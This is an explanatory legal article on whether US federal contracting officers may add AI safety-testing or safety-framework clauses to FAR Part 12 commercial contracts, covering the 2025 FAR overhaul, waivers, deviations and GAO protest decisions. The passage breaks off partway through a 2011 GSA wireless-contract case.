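# Customary commercial practice and the addition of AI safety clauses to FAR Part 12 contracts

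## What terms go into a federal contract for a commercial product?

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the rulebook that most US federal agencies follow when they buy goods and services. The FAR Council writes it, with members from the White House's procurement policy office, the Defense Department, NASA and the General Services Administration (GSA). Part 12 of the FAR covers purchases of commercial products and commercial services, and Part 52 contains the wording of the standard clauses. A contracting officer, an official with authority to sign and change federal contracts, applies these rules to each purchase. An engineer at the agency may want a term included, but only the contracting officer can put it in the contract.

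Part 12 currently exists in two versions. The Code of Federal Regulations still prints the older one (the codified text). The FAR Council issued a rewrite (the overhaul text) in August 2025, and agencies have applied it since late 2025 through class deviations, which are approvals to depart from the printed FAR for a whole class of contracts. As of August 2026, the codified scope statement in the Federal Acquisition Regulation still gave the aim of making federal buying more like private buying. The scope statement in the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul* text mentions only streamlining.

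Agencies can buy frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, in the same way as other commercial software. Someone who wants the government to use its buying power for safety might ask a contracting officer to add a testing-access clause, which would require the seller to let government evaluators test a model beyond ordinary customer use. Or they might ask for a safety-framework clause, which would require the seller to have, publish or follow a written policy for managing severe risks. Whether the officer may add either clause depends first on what a Part 12 contract is supposed to contain.

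The FAR defines "commercial" fairly broadly. A commercial product is of a type that the public or non-government organisations customarily use for non-governmental purposes, and that sellers have sold, leased or licensed to the public, or offered to. A commercial service is, roughly, one that sellers offer competitively and in substantial quantities at catalogue or market prices, on standard commercial terms. A product stays commercial after minor modifications for the government. Companies and individuals routinely buy access, at posted prices, to hosted AI models, which run on the servers of the developer or a cloud company and are reached through a web page or a programming interface. An agency that wants the same access is therefore buying something commercial, whether it is classed as software or as a service. A model that a developer built solely for an intelligence agency, with nothing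 like it on the market, would be harder to classify as commercial. The 2025 rewrite changed the definitions slightly, for instance by including construction in commercial services, but none of the changes described in *FAR Council Issues Rewrites to FAR Parts 8 and 12* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Crowell, concerns software.

### The rule Congress made in 1994

Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act in 1994 partly to stop agencies from loading purchases of ordinary goods with government-specific terms. The Act's rule on clauses, originally section 8002 and now 41 U.S.C. 3307, requires the FAR to contain a list of clauses for contracts to buy commercial end items. "To the maximum extent practicable", the list may include only clauses "required to implement provisions of law or executive orders" that apply to commercial purchases and clauses "determined to be consistent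 with standard commercial practice". When an agency buys commercial products, components or services, it may use only the listed clauses, again to the maximum extent practicable.

The qualifier allows exceptions when they are necessary, and Congress largely left the FAR Council to decide how broad those exceptions can be. The wording is stricter for subcontractors. The regulations must bar the government from making a prime contractor impose on its commercial suppliers any clause outside the same two groups, and that bar has no such qualifier, although a separate paragraph on which clauses may go into subcontracts does. This could matter for AI because agencies often buy software from a reseller or through a cloud company, which makes the model's developer a supplier to whoever signed the contract.

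Congress also required the FAR to set standards for waiving a listed clause when no law requires its use. Section 3307 has no matching procedure for adding a clause that is not on the list, so the FAR Council created its own approval requirements for additions, first in FAR 12.302(c) and now in the overhaul text, to hold agencies to the statutory limit.

In section 3307, Congress wrote "standard" commercial practice, but the FAR Council wrote "customary" in the regulation. A 2013 copy of Subpart 12.3 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, *Solicitation Provisions and Contract Clauses for the Acquisition of Commercial Items*, uses "customary" in both 12.301(a), which restates the statutory rule, and 12.302(c). Neither section 3307 nor that subpart defines its phrase. One could argue that "standard" suggests a term that sellers use across markets, while "customary" suits the habits of a single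 trade, since 12.302(c) refers to the practice for "the item being acquired". On that reading, a term could be customary among AI developers and unknown everywhere else.

That argument would be weak, though, because people in the field use the two words interchangeably. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2025), an association of companies that sell to the government, even includes the word "customary" in its quotation of section 3307.

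The Coalition's main complaint is the length of the clause list. In 1995, about a year after the Act, the list for commercial contracts had 28 clauses, six of which went into every contract. By the Coalition's count, the number of clauses that prime contractors must pass down to subcontractors has since risen from four to 27. The Coalition represents sellers, so it has an interest in a short list. This growth does not by itself breach the 1994 rule, because every new statute or executive order that applies to commercial purchases can add a clause.

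### The standard terms of sale: FAR 52.212-4

The second of Congress's two groups, terms that match commercial practice, lives mostly in one clause, FAR 52.212-4. (The number is less cryptic than it looks: 52 is the part that holds the text, and the 12 after the point marks the part that prescribes it.) The clause works as the government's general terms of purchase. Its November 2023 version, which the vendor SamSearch reprints, has these paragraphs:

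| Paragraph | Effect |
|---|---|
| (a) Inspection and acceptance | The seller may tender only items that conform to the contract; the government may inspect or test what the seller tenders |
| (b) Assignment | The seller may assign its right to payment to a bank or other lender |
| (c) Changes | The parties can change the terms only by written agreement |
| (d) Disputes | Disputes follow the Contract Disputes Act, and the seller keeps performing meanwhile |
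| (e) Definitions | The FAR's standard definitions apply |
| (f) Excusable delays | The seller is not in default for failures beyond its reasonable control |
| (g) Invoice | Sets out what an invoice must contain |
| (h) Patent indemnity | The seller covers the government against infringement claims |
| (i) Payment | The government pays for items it has accepted, on a statutory timetable |
| (j) Risk of loss | Stays with the seller until delivery |
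| (k) Taxes | The price includes them |
| (l) Termination for convenience | The government may end the contract when it likes, and pays for work done plus reasonable charges |
| (m) Termination for cause | The government may end the contract if the seller defaults or breaks its terms |
| (n) Title | Passes to the government on acceptance |
| (o) Warranty | The item is merchantable and fit for the purpose described in the contract |
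| (p) Limitation of liability | The seller does not pay consequential damages for defects in accepted items, unless an express warranty provides for them |
| (q) Other compliances | The seller obeys the laws that apply to its performance |
| (r) Laws unique to government contracts | Names statutes on matters such as kickbacks, lobbying and whistleblowers |
| (s) Order of precedence | Ranks the contract documents in case they conflict |
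| (t) | Reserved |
| (u) Unauthorized obligations | Voids licence terms under which the government would unlawfully promise to indemnify the seller |
| (v) Incorporation by reference | Makes the seller's formal representations part of the contract |

Most of these terms would be familiar to a company's purchasing department, but paragraphs (d), (l) and (r) would not, at least in this form. Paragraph (c) matters most for anyone thinking of adding terms later, because it requires both parties to agree to changes. In many non-commercial federal contracts, by contrast, the contracting officer can order certain changes alone and settle the price afterwards. An agency that buys access to a model this year and decides next year that it wants a testing right must therefore get the seller to agree. If the seller refuses, the agency's main leverage is its right under paragraph (l) to end the contract.

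The contracting officer may also adjust 52.212-4 for a particular purchase, which the FAR calls tailoring. When the FAR Council created the subpart, it explained in the Federal Register (1995) that officers and industry needed a simple standard set of terms, and that officers needed broad freedom to adapt it because private buyers adapt their terms too. The Council added that the 1994 Act required some limits on that freedom. One limit is that officers may not change the paragraphs that implement statutes. *May the Clause Be With You* (2024), a set of training slides from the Public Contracting Institute, lists those paragraphs in the codified text as assignments, disputes, payment, invoices, other compliances, laws unique to government contracts and unauthorized obligations. The overhaul text removes "other compliances" from the list and adds a paragraph on the right of the Comptroller General,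 who heads the Government Accountability Office, to examine the seller's records.

### The checklist, and the table that replaced it

FAR 52.212-5 held Congress's first group of clauses, those that carry out laws and executive orders. It is a long form that makes other FAR clauses part of the contract by reference. Some apply to every commercial purchase, and the contracting officer marks which of the others apply to the purchase at hand. Officers could not tailor FAR 52.212-5 itself. It remains in the printed FAR, and SamSearch reprints a version dated March 2026.

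Agencies that use the overhaul text no longer put 52.212-5 in their contracts. According to Crowell's alert, the overhaul also removed 52.212-3, a similar omnibus document for the seller's representations, and cut the number of provisions and clauses in Part 12 from 154 to 108. Section 12.205(b)(2) of the overhaul text replaces 52.212-5 with a table of individual clauses, and the contracting officer includes each clause whose conditions are met.

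The table lists the source of each clause, which makes it easy to compare with the 1994 rule. It has 81 rows, counting alternate versions separately. Sixty-seven come from a statute and seven from an executive order, including 52.222-90, on discrimination in contractors' diversity programmes. The remaining seven are labelled "Other". They include clauses on identity checks for contractor staff and on security requirements, which hardly seem like standard practice between private companies. The FAR Council presumably relies on the words "to the maximum extent practicable" to include them. The government therefore has very few terms of its own that come from neither a law nor the market, and the FAR Council chose them for the whole government. No clause title in the table mentions artificial intelligence.

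Agencies are already applying the change, but it is not yet permanent. The health department (HHS) has issued a deviation instructing its staff to leave the removed clauses out of new solicitations and contracts. The Defense Department's contracting officers have used the revised Part 12 since 1 February 2026, under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12*. On 18 September 2026 the FAR Council published a proposed rule that would write the rewrite into the Code of Federal Regulations, with comments due by 19 October. The law firm Wiley notes in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that the Council has given no date for a final rule. According to the National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026), the proposal would permanently remove 52.212-5 and have the instructions for each FAR clause state whether that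 clause applies to commercial purchases.

### Where the seller's own licence fits

Software companies sell under their own terms, either a licence agreement or, for a hosted product, terms of service, often with a usage policy attached. Under section 12.107 of the FAR overhaul text, agencies acquire commercial software on the licence terms that sellers customarily give the public, so long as those terms are consistent with federal law and meet the government's needs. The government should then have only the rights in the licence "contained in any addendum to the contract". As a general rule, the agency must not require the seller to hand over technical information about its software that it does not customarily give the public. This restriction is relevant to any demand for safety documentation.

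An addendum is an attachment that adds to or changes the standard terms. Under the codified text, the contracting officer ticks a box on Standard Form 1449, the government's order form for commercial purchases, to show that the contract has one. A contract for a hosted model might consist of the form with its schedule (for example, a number of user accounts for twelve months at a set price), clause 52.212-4 incorporated by reference, the applicable clauses from the table, and the developer's terms of service as an addendum.

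When these documents conflict, paragraph (s) of 52.212-4 determines which one takes precedence. In the codified order, the schedule of supplies and services ranks first, followed by the paragraphs of 52.212-4 that officers may not tailor, then 52.212-5, then addenda, expressly including software licence agreements. Solicitation provisions rank next, followed by the other paragraphs of 52.212-4, Standard Form 1449, other documents and attachments, and finally the specification.

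Because the licence ranks in the middle, it overrides some of the contract's standard paragraphs but not others. If the developer's terms require arbitration of all disputes, the Disputes paragraph overrides them because it ranks second. If the terms let the developer revise them by posting a new version online, that term prevails on the face of the ranking, even though the Changes paragraph requires written agreement, because Changes is one of the "other" paragraphs that rank below the addenda. The inspection paragraph also ranks below a licence that forbids customers to probe the model. A careful contracting officer will notice such terms and negotiate the licence before signing.

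GSA, which runs the government-wide contracts through which many agencies buy software, was dissatisfied with the standard clause, 52.212-4, and wrote its own version. GSA's *Contract Terms and Conditions*, a deviation from 52.212-4, replaces the order-of-precedence paragraph and adds a paragraph (w). The new order ranks the seller's licence below all the paragraphs of the clause, and paragraph (w) makes several common licence terms, including automatic renewal, unenforceable against the government. The same developer's terms can therefore have different force in different agencies' contracts. The overhaul also removed 52.212-5 and relettered 52.212-4, so the paragraph on unauthorized obligations is now (s). The order of precedence for a particular purchase is the one in that contract's version of the clause.

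### Clauses and requirements

Besides these terms, the contract must describe the product or service the government is buying. Procurement law calls this description the requirement and handles it separately from clauses. FAR 2.101 defines a clause as "a term or condition" that is used in contracts, or in both solicitations and contracts, and applies after award. A term that appears only in the solicitation and stops applying at award is a provision. Requirements have their own part of the FAR, Part 11, *Describing Agency Needs*. The overhaul text's format for a combined notice and solicitation also has separate entries for the "description of requirements" and the list of clauses.

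Congress also treated clauses and requirements differently. Clauses must be required by law or consistent with customary commercial practice. Under section 3307(b), agencies must, as far as practicable, state requirements as functions to perform, performance to reach or essential physical characteristics, and define them so that commercial products can meet them. Agencies must also use market research to find out what is available and, where a commercial product nearly fits, consider reasonable changes to the requirement. An agency thus has considerable freedom to ask for what it needs, but it should not ask for something no one sells and treat the purchase as commercial.

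Some requirements for an AI model are easy to classify. A requirement that the model answer questions in Spanish, or refuse a stated share of requests for help with malware in an agreed test, describes how the product performs. A requirement that the developer let government evaluators into its offices, or notify the agency of serious incidents for three years after delivery, concerns what the seller does and is therefore a term in the sense of FAR 2.101. Many other requirements are harder to classify. For example, "The contractor shall supply a model that an independent laboratory has evaluated for biological-weapons risk" can be read as describing a characteristic of the product, but its practical effect is to make the developer commission a test.

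The definition of "clause" in FAR 2.101 does little to settle such cases because it covers almost any sentence that binds the seller after award. Under the codified text, contracting officers could put a longer product description and extra terms in the same addendum. Whether a term is called a clause matters more under the overhaul text, because its bar on additions covers "other provisions or clauses", while the codified 12.302(c) covered "any additional terms or conditions".

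Under the codified order of precedence, a safety requirement in the schedule outranks everything else in the contract, including the seller's licence. If it appears only in a separate specification, it ranks last, and the licence would override it.

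## What did FAR 12.302 require, and what has replaced it?

For three decades, a contracting officer who wanted to add a term to a commercial contract had to start with FAR 12.302, which the FAR Council wrote in 1995. CustomsMobile's *Tailoring of provisions and clauses for the acquisition of commercial products*, a February 2026 copy of the federal regulations, still includes the full section, but most officers now use a short replacement.

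### Tailoring under the codified text

Paragraph (a) of 12.302 lets contracting officers tailor two standard documents to suit the market: 52.212-1, the instructions to companies making offers, and 52.212-4, the general terms of purchase. Officers must first do market research, a documented inquiry into what sellers offer and on what terms. The FAR Council gave three reasons for allowing changes: agencies buy a broad range of things, commercial practices vary, and the government's share differs from market to market. The last reason presumably means that an agency can expect more say over terms where the government is a major buyer. An agency that buys a few thousand accounts from a chatbot developer with millions of customers is not a major buyer.

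Paragraph (b) of the codified text listed the seven paragraphs of 52.212-4 that officers could not tailor. The list did not include inspection, changes or warranty, which someone concerned with AI safety would most likely want to rewrite. Officers could therefore tailor those paragraphs, subject to paragraph (c).

Paragraph (c) contained the main rule. The contracting officer could not tailor a clause, "or otherwise include any additional terms or conditions", in a manner inconsistent with customary commercial practice for the item, unless the agency approved a waiver. This applied even if the officer left 52.212-4 unchanged and put an unusual obligation in an attachment, because the obligation was still an additional term. A term that matched customary practice needed no waiver. Codified 12.301(e) let officers add other FAR clauses at their discretion, as long as they stayed within 12.302.

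Paragraph (d) requires officers to tailor by addendum. An addendum may include, for example, options, warranties and "any other terms or conditions necessary for the performance of the proposed contract". An officer could cite those words to justify a safety term, but they describe where added terms go and do not lift the ban in (c).

The word "inconsistent" is harder to apply to a new product. Suppose that companies buying access to AI models have never discussed independent testing with the developers. One could argue that a testing term cannot be inconsistent with customary practice because no practice on testing exists, or that it is inconsistent because companies customarily buy without one. The text of 12.302 does not settle this, and the answer depends partly on how the protest decisions treat evidence of market practice.

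### What a waiver request had to show

A waiver request under 12.302(c) had to describe the customary practice found in the marketplace, support the need for a term inconsistent with that practice, and include a determination that using the customary practice was inconsistent with the government's needs.

Suppose an agency wants to buy accounts on a hosted model and have its own evaluators test the model with the safety filters off. If market research found that developers sell access to companies only with the filters on, the waiver request would describe that practice. It would also explain why the agency needs the test, perhaps because its staff will use the model with sensitive biological data and the agency wants to know what the model could reveal if someone got past the filters. The contracting officer would also have to determine that buying on the ordinary terms would not meet the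 agency's needs.

The last step is probably the hardest, because a term can be useful even when the ordinary terms are adequate. An agency that has bought the same model on ordinary terms for two years would have to explain what changed, and a general belief that more testing is good would not be enough.

A waiver could cover one contract or a class of contracts, but the contracts in a class had to be for "that specific item". An agency could plausibly have obtained one waiver for all its purchases of a particular model. It is much less clear whether one waiver could have covered every AI model the agency buys, because customary terms may differ between products, such as a hosted chatbot and a model the customer runs on its own servers.

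### Who could approve a waiver

The FAR let each agency choose which official approved waivers. The State Department's supplement to the FAR required approval from the head of the contracting activity, the official in charge of a purchasing organisation within an agency. The Defense Department had the same rule before the overhaul, according to CustomsMobile's copy of its supplement. The Agriculture Department's supplement, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Tailoring of provisions and clauses for the acquisition of commercial items*, had the same rule and also told officers to put the waiver and its supporting documents in the contract file. The Commerce Department's supplement, also reprinted by CustomsMobile, referred officers to a separate acquisition manual.

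Another supplement on the government's acquisition website, *Tailoring of provisions and clauses for the acquisition of commercial products*, delegated approval to one level above the contracting officer, which could be the officer's immediate supervisor. It let officers include, without more market research, terms that could reasonably be presumed to apply in both government and commercial markets, such as shipping instructions for extreme climates. It also said officers "must use their authority to tailor" the standard terms where the government's needs required it.

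The same safety term could thus need a senior official's signature at one agency and a supervisor's at another. The FAR required the same three showings at every agency, but an official who sees such requests every week may well interpret the showings differently from one who sees two a year.

### What the overhaul text allows

In the overhaul text, section 12.302 is a single sentence on subcontracts. The rules on tailoring, waivers and additions are now in 12.205. An agency supplement that still cites "waivers under FAR 12.302(c)" therefore refers to a paragraph that is not in the overhaul text.

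Under 12.205(b) of the *FAR Overhaul* text, officers may still tailor 52.212-4, except for its protected paragraphs, "to reflect customary commercial practice". The codified text allowed any change that was not inconsistent with customary practice, whereas an officer now needs a customary practice for the change to reflect. This matters for products on which the market has no settled habits. If private buyers and AI developers have no custom about safety testing either way, an officer could have argued for a testing right under the old wording, but would find it hard to argue that the right reflects customary practice.

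The word "waiver" has also changed its meaning. A codified waiver let the officer depart from customary commercial practice, whereas a waiver under 12.205(d)(1) lets the officer drop or rewrite an authorised clause that the officer finds inconsistent with that practice, provided the clause does not implement a statute or executive order. The head of the contracting activity approves the change for a single purchase, and the senior procurement executive, who manages purchasing for the whole agency, approves it for a class of purchases.

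This power does not let officers waive most clauses in the overhaul's table, because those clauses come from a statute or an executive order. It covers only the seven labelled "Other", the unprotected paragraphs of 52.212-4, and any non-statutory clauses an agency has added.

The last group matters for AI. If an agency wrote its own safety-framework clause and no law required it, a contracting officer could determine that the clause was inconsistent with how developers sell to everyone else, and the head of the contracting activity could approve leaving it out. A developer with a popular product would have a reason to ask for this in each negotiation. Customary practice was already an obstacle to adding such a clause under the codified text, and the overhaul text also makes it a ground for removing one.

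Sections 12.205(b) and 12.205(d)(1) overlap somewhat. Both cover changes that bring a clause closer to commercial practice, but only (d)(1) mentions approval by the head of the contracting activity. If (d)(1) applied to 52.212-4, a contracting officer would need that approval to adjust the warranty paragraph to match the market, which officers have done on their own authority since 1995. The better reading is probably that the specific permission for 52.212-4 applies on its own and (d)(1) governs the other clauses. A cautious officer might get the approval anyway.

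### Adding a clause

In the overhaul text, whether officers may add a clause depends on authorisation rather than customary commercial practice. Under 12.205(d)(2), they may include "other provisions or clauses" in a commercial solicitation or contract only if the agency issues a deviation under FAR Part 1 or an agency supplement directs the use of the clause in commercial purchases.

The "other" clauses are those that 12.205 does not already authorise. Besides its table of required clauses, 12.205 lets officers use clauses from five other parts of the FAR as needed. These cover certain contract types, options, data rights, construction and government property. None of them concerns safety testing, although an officer could use the data clauses to settle who owns the test results.

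The defence supplement contains an example of the exception. The revised version that DoD issued with its class deviation has a table of 15 solicitation provisions for commercial purchases, in addition to those in the FAR. The table cites a statute as the source for most of them. For one, on the use of a database that scores suppliers' performance risk, it lists the source as "Other", as the FAR table does for seven. A defence contracting officer includes that provision because the supplement requires it, and does not have to show that private companies do anything similar.

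Agencies already had their own clauses for commercial purchases before the overhaul. CustomsMobile's *Solicitation provisions and contract clauses for the acquisition of commercial products*, a copy of the Education Department's supplement, contains a paragraph authorising one such clause. But codified 12.301(f) allowed only clauses that reflected a statute specific to the agency or that the senior procurement executive (or the agency's representative on the FAR Council) had approved. The overhaul's exception for supplements does not repeat that limit. Other controls on agency regulations remain, and their effect on an AI clause would depend on how the agency adopts it.

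### How a deviation works

FAR Part 1 sets the procedure for deviations. Its printed version lets an agency grant one when necessary to meet the agency's specific needs, unless a law, executive order or regulation forbids it. An individual deviation affects one contract action. The agency head or a delegated official authorises it, and the contracting officer records the justification and approval in the contract file. An agency that expects to need a class deviation permanently should propose a change to the FAR instead.

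The overhaul simplified the process for class deviations and removed special terms for NASA and the Defense Department, according to Wiley's tracking page, *FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*. Part 12 also requires an agency that approves a class deviation or class waiver to send a copy to the chair of the Civilian Agency Acquisition Council or, for defence agencies, to the director of the office that maintains the defence supplement. Part 12 has no such requirement for a deviation that covers one contract, so an unusual term in a single AI purchase could easily go unnoticed outside the agency.

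DoD's revised supplement contains an example of a class deviation. In September 2023 the Department approved, for three years, an omnibus clause for its contract-writing software, which selects the clauses for a particular commercial purchase. Officers who use the software must include the omnibus clause. Without an extension, the approval would have lapsed in September 2026.

The official who approves a deviation under this procedure considers whether the agency needs it and whether the law allows it. Neither question depends on customary commercial practice. The agency might well look at the market to answer them, but Part 12 no longer requires the three showings that 12.302(c) did.

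| | Codified 12.302(c): waiver | Overhaul 12.205(d)(1): waiver | Overhaul 12.205(d)(2): deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers approval | Tailoring a clause, or adding any term, in a manner inconsistent with customary commercial practice | Dropping or rewriting an authorised clause that is inconsistent with customary commercial practice | Including a clause that 12.205 does not authorise |
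| What the officer must show | The practice in the market; the need for the term; that the customary practice does not meet the government's needs | That the clause does not implement a statute or executive order; that its content is inconsistent with customary practice | Part 12 sets no test; Part 1 calls for a justification based on the agency's needs |
| Who approves | The official named in agency procedures, from one level above the contracting officer to the head of the contracting activity | Head of the contracting activity for one purchase; senior procurement executive for a class | Agency head or a delegate |
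| What needs no approval | Terms consistent with customary practice | Probably, tailoring 52.212-4 to reflect customary practice | Clauses that an agency supplement directs officers to include |
| Who receives a copy | No one, under 12.302 itself | The relevant acquisition council or office, for class waivers | The relevant acquisition council or office, for class deviations |

### Does the new wording still forbid unusual terms?

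Read literally, 12.205(d)(2) forbids unauthorised clauses, whether or not they are unusual. Two examples show how far this departs from the old rule.

Cloud companies often promise business customers a credit when the service is down for too long. Under the codified text, a contracting officer could add a clause requiring such credits without approval because it matched customary commercial practice. Under the overhaul text, a free-standing clause on service credits is an "other" clause and needs a deviation, however common it is. The officer can probably get the same result by accepting the seller's own service agreement or by tailoring 52.212-4, so although the rule is now stricter for ordinary commercial terms, the difference is mostly formal.

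An officer might want to add a clause that requires the developer to publish a policy for managing severe risks from its models, and that no private customer has ever asked for. Under the codified text, the officer needed a waiver with all three showings. Under the overhaul text, the officer needs no approval if the agency's supplement directs the clause's use, and needs a deviation if the supplement is silent. In either case, the clause's departure from commercial practice does not by itself block it. The rule is now looser for unusual terms that an agency adopts as policy, but it may be harder to satisfy for an officer acting alone, especially at an agency where a supervisor could once sign the waiver.

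### Does "clause" cover less than "terms or conditions"?

If the overhaul's phrase "other provisions or clauses" is narrower than the codified "any additional terms or conditions", a contracting officer could avoid the deviation process by putting a safety obligation somewhere other than a clause.

The narrower reading has some support. Another section of the overhaul text describes a purchase order as an offer to buy "upon specified terms and conditions", so the FAR Council had the broader phrase available. Software licences are also full of terms that no FAR clause contains. If each of those terms were an "other clause", almost every software purchase would need a deviation, which the FAR Council can hardly have intended. At least some contract terms must therefore fall outside the bar.

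*FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* explains that under the principles in the overhauled Part 1, the people running a purchase may assume that a practice is allowed if it serves the government's interests, the FAR does not address it, and no law or regulation prohibits it. This also gives the officer a basis for including a term that 12.205(d)(2) does not cover.

The wide definition of a clause in FAR 2.101 supports the broader reading. The change of wording may also mean very little. In a June 2026 proposed rule, the FAR Council listed simplifying the text into plain language among the general aims of the overhaul. A drafter could easily have cut "or otherwise include any additional terms or conditions" to shorten the sentence, without meaning to free anything from control.

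The licence example gives the narrower reading only limited support. Section 12.107 expressly authorises the seller's customary licence, so the licence can be exempt without exempting terms that the agency writes. An obligation that the government drafts and imposes on the seller after award probably counts as a clause, even if the officer puts it in an attachment with a different heading. A description of the product, such as a minimum score on an agreed safety test, is more likely to fall outside the bar. The status of obligations between these two is uncertain, and an officer who relies on the heading alone takes a risk.

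The words "other provisions or clauses" are not restricted to standard clauses, though one could argue from the bar's purpose that they leave out a term written for one purchase. Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* reports that, according to the overhaul website, the corresponding change in the 2026 proposal aimed to prevent agencies from including clauses not intended for commercial contracts. The familiar problem was that officers copied clauses written for weapons programmes or custom engineering into purchases of ordinary goods. However, sellers would object to a new government-specific obligation at least as much as to an old one.

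Section 12.401 of the overhaul text requires no written clauses for micro-purchases, which are very small purchases that agencies make mainly with a government charge card, but it "does not prohibit the use of any clause". An office that buys a handful of chatbot accounts this way could ask for a safety term, but it would have almost no leverage because the developer can point to its posted terms.

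### Does the 1994 statute fill the gap?

A deviation from the FAR does not release an agency from a statute, and section 3307 still favours clauses that a law or executive order requires or that match commercial practice. A seller could therefore argue that a safety clause with neither basis violates the 1994 Act, even if the agency put it in a supplement and followed 12.205 in full.

The argument has some force, but the words "to the maximum extent practicable" weaken it. An agency that documented why ordinary terms were inadequate could answer that omitting the clause was not practicable, which is close to what a waiver request under 12.302(c) had to establish. An agency that skipped this analysis because the overhaul text no longer requires it would have a weaker answer if a seller challenged the clause. For an unusual safety term, an officer would be wise to document the three showings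 from the old rule, even though no agency regulation now requires them.

The statute does not cover everything the codified ban did. It limits only clauses, so the dispute over what counts as a clause matters here too. An agency that avoided the clause rules by calling a testing obligation a requirement would still have a separate duty under the Act to define its needs so that commercial products can meet them.

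### Which text applies to which agency

An executive order of April 2025 began the overhaul by directing the FAR Council to reduce the regulation to what statutes require or sound procurement needs. On 2 May 2025 the Council told agencies to issue their own class deviations within 30 days of each new part's release, according to a Commerce Department memorandum (2025). The Council issued the new Part 12 on 14 August 2025. GSA's deviation for it took effect on 3 November, as Crowell noted, and the Defense Department's took effect on 1 February 2026.

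Which text applies depends on the agency and the date of the solicitation, because each agency switched separately. GSA officers used the codified text for solicitations issued in October 2025 and the overhaul text for those issued a month later. Defence officers used the codified text for three months longer than GSA. DoD's deviation stays in force until the Department rescinds it or the FAR and the defence supplement incorporate it.

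GSA's version also affects other agencies' purchases. Under section 12.200 of the *FAR Overhaul* text, an agency must buy from a priority source, such as GSA's Federal Supply Schedules, if one offers a commercial product that meets its needs. If an AI model is already on a schedule, GSA's officers have settled the basic terms before the buying agency gets involved.

The Defense Department also uses Part 12 for some products that no one else buys. Its revised supplement lets contracting officers treat supplies and services from nontraditional defence contractors as commercial. These are, roughly, companies that have not recently done defence work under the government's full cost-accounting rules. Some AI developers may qualify, and a model that one of them builds only for the military could come under Part 12, with its limits on added clauses. It would make little sense to ask what private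 buyers customarily agree to for that model, so the overhaul's rule is easier to apply to it than the codified one.

A seller unhappy with an added clause might argue that the old 12.302(c) remains the law because it is still in print. The agency would answer that Part 1 allows class deviations and that its own deviation tells officers to use the overhaul text. The agency probably has the better case, but this is an unusual use of deviations, which normally adjust a rule to one agency's needs. Here, virtually every agency has adopted the same replacement for the whole FAR.

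### The rulemaking

To make the overhaul permanent, the FAR Council has to publish proposed rules and take public comment. It published the first four of a planned 12 on 23 June 2026. Wiley's alert *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) reports that, under a proposed section 1.109, the Council would periodically ask the public whether clauses that no statute or executive order requires should expire. A clause would stay in force until a rulemaking removed it. A safety clause that the Council added on its own initiative would therefore face repeated review, while one that Congress required would not.

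The Council is also considering moving every clause into a new subpart, with numbers that begin with 52.4 instead of 52.2. That would renumber 52.212-4, so any agency clause that refers to it would need an update.

The proposed rule for Part 12, FAR Case 2026-003, followed in September. It would replace the overhaul's clause tables with an instruction for each clause. According to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, proposed 12.205(c)(2) would let agencies use an individual or class deviation to include a clause whose instruction does not authorise commercial use. The National Law Review describes the proposal similarly and adds that it would shift much of the work of determining which clauses apply from contractors to the government. Agencies could still tailor clauses but would have to identify the changes, so an AI developer could more easily spot a rewritten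 inspection paragraph. Neither account mentions a return to the codified ban on terms inconsistent with customary practice.

Under the proposal, section 12.101 would be titled "Requirement" and would direct agencies more plainly to buy commercial products that meet their needs, according to National Law Review's *5 FAR Overhaul Changes Government Contractors Should Watch* (2026). An agency that wanted a model with unusual safety obligations would find it harder to justify leaving Part 12 to get them.

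The proposal also has a narrow exception to the rule against demanding software information that sellers do not customarily give the public. An agency could require documentation of specific modifications that the seller made at government expense to meet the solicitation's requirements. For example, an agency that paid a developer to adjust a model for the agency's use could require a record of that adjustment. The exception would not cover the developer's records of how it trained or tested the original model.

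In June, Wiley reported that the final rules were widely expected to take effect before the end of the year. They do not seem to have taken effect by 28 October, when *GAO Marketplace Ruling Untangles FAR Overhaul Conflicts* (Chiow and Lopez, 2026) still described contracting officials as struggling to fit new deviation-based authorities into solicitations that use familiar FAR concepts.

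## How is customary commercial practice proved?

A supplier that objects to a term in a federal solicitation can file a bid protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress and recommends remedies, or with the US Court of Federal Claims, which can order an agency to stop. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reviews that court's decisions. The disputes over customary practice discussed here concern groceries, mobile phones and rubbish collection rather than AI, and they all arose under the codified 12.302. They still partly settle what happens when a market has no practice on a point, which the text of 12.302 leaves open.

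### Silence from suppliers

In October 1998 a purchasing office of the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) asked for offers to supply food to federal installations around Washington. Large food distributors often buy through a central purchasing company, which transfers the goods to its affiliates at a mark-up. The solicitation required sellers to disclose any profit on these transfers or leave it out of their prices. Smelkinson Sysco, a distributor, protested that commercial customers do not ask for this and that its accounting system did not record the profit on each transfer.

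The agency replied that it had discussed its food programme at several industry conferences, that other recent solicitations had contained the same clause, and that no other company had objected. It also argued that distributors price in many different ways, so the clause could not be inconsistent with customary practice. GAO sustained the protest in *Smelkinson Sysco Food Services* (1999). Nothing showed that the agency had raised the disclosure terms at those conferences, and GAO held that silence does not replace market research. Because the agency had conceded that no customary practice required this disclosure, GAO concluded that it needed a waiver.

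An officer might make much the same argument for a testing right in an AI contract, but the agency in the food case lost with it. The cases differ in that food distribution was an established trade and a Sysco vice president had sworn to how it worked. Still, GAO required the agency to support its term rather than requiring the seller to show a practice that ruled it out.

The agency relied on a similar dispute that the same purchasing programme had won two years earlier, over a clause on rebates and discounts. GAO distinguished that dispute because in that earlier case the agency had asked industry representatives about the particular clause and received comments supporting it. Whether industry contact proved a clause customary could therefore depend on what the agency had asked.

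### An official's experience

In November 2011 GSA asked wireless carriers for quotations on a government-wide arrangement for phones and service, which it expected to be worth $1.6 billion over five years. Verizon objected to several terms, including one on "sales leakage". GSA wanted federal offices and other eligible customers to buy through the new arrangement, so the clause treated orders they placed for the same services under other contracts as orders under the arrangement, at its prices. It also required the carrier to audit its sales regularly, find such orders and steer future ones to the arrangement.

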